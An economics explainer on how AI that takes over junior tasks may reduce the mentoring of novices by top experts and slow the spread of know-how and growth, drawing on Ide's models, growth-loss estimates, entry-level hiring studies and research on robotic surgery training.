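Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE, focus on the limited time of people who have the know-how. As Talamàs summarises their joint work, firms organise themselves to make the best use of this scarce knowledge. Less experienced workers handle ordinary problems and take hard ones to an expert. Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy.

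Suppose each junior mechanic in a mill deals with ten faults a day, solves eight, and takes the other two to an expert, who spends half an hour on each. Each junior then uses an hour of the expert's time a day, so an expert who works eight hours can support eight juniors. If an AI tool helped juniors solve nine faults out of ten, the same expert could support sixteen, and the expert's know-how would reach twice as many looms even if no junior learned any of it.

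Who gains depends on whether the AI can work alone. A tool that only advises people helps the least skilled workers most, because they can solve problems they used to pass on to experts, whose help becomes less valuable. An autonomous agent competes with the least skilled by doing their jobs, but it also gives experts cheap assistants. Ide and Talamàs find that autonomous AI raises total output considerably more than AI that only advises, and also increases inequality. Talamàs also warns of a sharp divide between regions with plenty of computing power and regions without it, since most AI-relevant computing power is in advanced economies.

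### Fewer juniors beside the best experts

An agent that does juniors' work also takes away the practice they need to become experts. Garicano and Rayo model this problem for one master and one trainee. Ide models it for a whole economy, where it matters which experts the trainees work with.

People in Ide's model spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert's project consists of routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by novices. Novices become as skilled as the expert they work with. Each working expert trains ℓ novices. Every generation is the same size, so if ℓ is 2, the better half of the experts train all the novices, and the other half attract none. The top 1% of experts then train 2% of the next generation.

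The share of people above any high skill level therefore multiplies by ℓ each generation. Combined with the same Pareto tail as before, this means that output multiplies by

ℓ^θ

each generation. The number of novices per expert does the job that the meeting rate did in the earlier models.

To check the formula, Ide used the number of workers per first-level manager in the United States, which fell from 1.56 in 1990 to 1.31 in 2010. With θ at 0.5 and a generation of 22 years, these ratios imply annual growth of 1.02% and 0.62%. Output per person grew by an average of 1.56% a year from 1990 to 2025, so the mechanism could account for 40 to 65% of that growth. The check is loose because many workers are not novices and many managers are not the best people to learn from.

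When machines can do more routine tasks, each top expert needs fewer novices. Output rises immediately, partly because the freed novices let some less skilled experts start producing. But those novices now learn from worse mentors and later teach the next generation what they learned, so growth can slow even if every young person still has a job. With the same θ and generation length, a 10% fall in ℓ would lower growth by about 0.24 percentage points a year.

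Novices would be willing to pay to keep their places with the best experts, since the training would raise their later earnings. But like Garicano and Rayo's trainee, they have no money, and no lender will accept know-how as collateral. They can offer only their labour, which automation has just made less useful.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a senior auditor runs two audits with four juniors on each, and AI replaces one junior per audit. She now trains six people instead of eight. But if the AI also saves her enough time to run a third audit, she trains nine. Ide explains that she is unlikely to save that much time when the AI is barely better than a junior, or when the slowest human on a project determines how long she has to supervise it. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of junior positions better than an expansion of experts' work, but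 he leaves the eventual outcome open.

### How large the loss might be

The September 2025 version of Ide's paper estimated the loss directly. If a is the share of novices' tasks that AI automates, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and T is the number of years in a generation, annual growth falls by

(1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)].

Ide set growth before AI at 2%, T at 20 years and θ at 0.5. The table shows the fall in annual growth, in percentage points.

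| Share of novices' tasks automated | x = 50% | x = 65% | x = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The middle column, with losses of 0.05 to 0.35 points, was his main estimate. Lowering θ to 0.28, a value from another study, cut those losses to between 0.02 and 0.10 points.

Ide described the exercise as an illustration, not a forecast. Ide assumed that AI replaces novices' work instead of assisting it, that no new junior jobs appear, and that people learn nothing from their peers. All three assumptions make the estimated loss larger. But the 30% scenario relied on 2023 and 2024 estimates of AI's reach, and today's agents can do far more.

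A one-off gain from faster diffusion could outweigh such a loss for a long time. If closing half of the gap to the frontier raised output by 21%, a growth loss of 0.35 points a year would take about 57 years to cancel the gain, and a loss of 0.17 points would take nearly 120. But if AI raised productivity by only 7%, as in one forecast that Ide used, the larger loss would cancel the gain in 20 years.

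The newest version, from June 2026, no longer gives the estimate of 0.05 to 0.35 points in its main text. Ide now calculates how far ℓ would have to fall to cancel AI's immediate benefit within one generation. If AI multiplies output by G, the answer is

1 − G^(−1/θ).

To cancel the gain in Daron Acemoglu's forecast, which Ide converts to a 1.2% rise in output, ℓ would have to fall by 2.3%. For a more optimistic forecast by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, equivalent to an 11.7% rise, it would have to fall by 19.8%. Acemoglu expected AI to affect about 5% of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel about 30%, so Ide considers falls of this size possible. Both forecasts date from 2024, however, and a larger benefit would be harder to cancel. If AI raised output by 50%, ℓ would have to fall by 56%.

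In the earlier version, novices cannot tell good experts from bad, meet them at random, and learn more by working with more of them. In the new version, novices know which experts are best and compete to work with them, so automation does harm by pushing novices towards weaker mentors. The new assumption is more realistic for law firms and banks, whose reputations are public, than for small workshops.

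The earlier version also included a model of AI assistants, which the new main text omits. Assistants could make up for some of the lost training by giving people access to expertise they never acquired, but they could also make training less attractive. Suppose a well-trained mechanic produces $100,000 a year and a badly trained one $60,000. If an assistant raises the badly trained mechanic's output to $85,000 and doesn't change the other's, training adds only $15,000 a year instead of $40,000, and fewer beginners will accept low pay to get it. Output is higher at first, but fewer people end up knowing more than the assistant does.

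### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Most of the studies Ide reviews suggest that they are. Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's rapid adoption in 2023, weekly postings for entry-level white-collar jobs fell by 18% in occupations more exposed to generative AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found substantial job losses among young workers in the most exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in them held steady or grew. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who used American CVs and job postings, call this pattern "seniority-biased technological change". Studies from Britain and from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found that young workers did worse in exposed occupations.

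Other results are more encouraging. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages rose for younger workers as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the data may be too coarse to show the losses. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI replaced some low-paid administrative work but helped younger and less experienced workers in production jobs.

Comparing young and old workers in the same occupation helps rule out a general slump in that occupation, but it does less to rule out other causes that affect beginners first. For example, a firm cutting costs for any reason will often stop hiring before it dismisses experienced staff. AI is a plausible cause of the decline, but these comparisons can't show that it is the only one.

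They also don't measure whom young people work for, which matters most in Ide's model. Nobody has yet tracked where the displaced beginners went. Press reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. This would look harmless in employment figures, but in the model it is how growth slows. The model may be too pessimistic, because it treats all novices as identical. A talented graduate who joins a lagging firm could bring ideas that its managers lack.

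Older research suggests that first jobs have lasting effects. Oyer found that when a good job market let academic economists start at higher-ranked institutions, they produced more research throughout their careers. Arellano-Bover found that workers who started at larger firms earned more over their lifetimes, and attributed this to better training and opportunities to develop.

If AI reduces access to good mentors, Ide suggests subsidies for hiring young workers into junior roles, more flexible minimum wages for them, or taxes on entry-level automation. He recommends first checking whether the top experts are training fewer people, since no correction would be needed if automation lets them train more.

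### Surgeons who rarely got to operate

Matthew Beane's research on robotic surgery shows how a machine can disrupt training without learning anything itself. Surgeons traditionally learned by the rule "see one, do one, teach one". Trainees took part in real operations from early on because the senior surgeon needed another pair of hands. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon do much more of the operation alone. Trainees tend to be slower and less precise, so giving them the controls can prolong the operation and increase the risk to the patient.

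As Ide recounts, Beane found that surgeons were leaving trainees out of the hands-on parts of complex procedures. A chief of surgery told him that most new surgeons lacked critical skills, adding, "They haven't had any experience doing it." Some trainees became skilled with the robot, but through methods outside the approved training. Beane and Anthony found a similar problem in investment banks, where senior bankers used software to get data and calculations they had once requested from junior analysts, and so had less contact with the analysts.

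These studies are better evidence of how training breaks down than of how often it does. They also show a risk that is easy to miss if we think of AI as a way to capture know-how. The surgical robot moves as the surgeon directs it and does not acquire the surgeon's judgement. It removes the assistant's job, and the surgeon remains the only one who knows how to do the work.

### Could AI keep the knowledge instead?

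If an AI system did acquire an expert's judgement, a company could preserve it indefinitely by storing the model's weights, whereas human know-how can disappear when experts retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the extreme case of nuclear weapons and argued that losing a single generation of skilled engineers could force their successors almost to reinvent the bomb.

In Ide's model, an expert's limited time caps ℓ, the number of novices the expert can train. Copying a skilled AI agent takes none of the expert's time, so this limit would not apply. If every firm could use the best agent, all firms would be close to the frontier, and losing good mentors would hardly slow diffusion. Growth would then depend on how quickly someone improved the frontier, as in the example where firms had nothing better to copy.

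Ide suggests that AI could also help people produce new know-how by trying out and recombining practices. An AI system that compared maintenance routines in a thousand mills might find improvements that no single mechanic could have noticed. If such systems kept improving the practice by themselves, having fewer human experts would not necessarily slow growth.

AI could also slow learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show in a model that AI agents can replace people's own efforts to learn and so erode the stock of public knowledge. Talamàs warns managers against an "efficiency trap", in which they use AI without learning from it, and recommends that people and machines keep teaching each other. Ide argues that even if AI makes much of today's expertise obsolete, people will probably still need judgement to tell when AI's output is reliable. This argument will weaken if AI becomes better than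 people at checking AI's work.

The timing supports the optimistic view. If it takes 20 years to become a leading expert, a failure to train beginners in 2026 will not reduce the supply of leading experts until the mid-2040s, so AI only has to be able to replace them by then. At the current pace of progress, that seems likely for most work done on computers. It is less certain for surgery or loom repair, where much of the skill is physical and hard to record, so cutting back on training is riskiest in these jobs.
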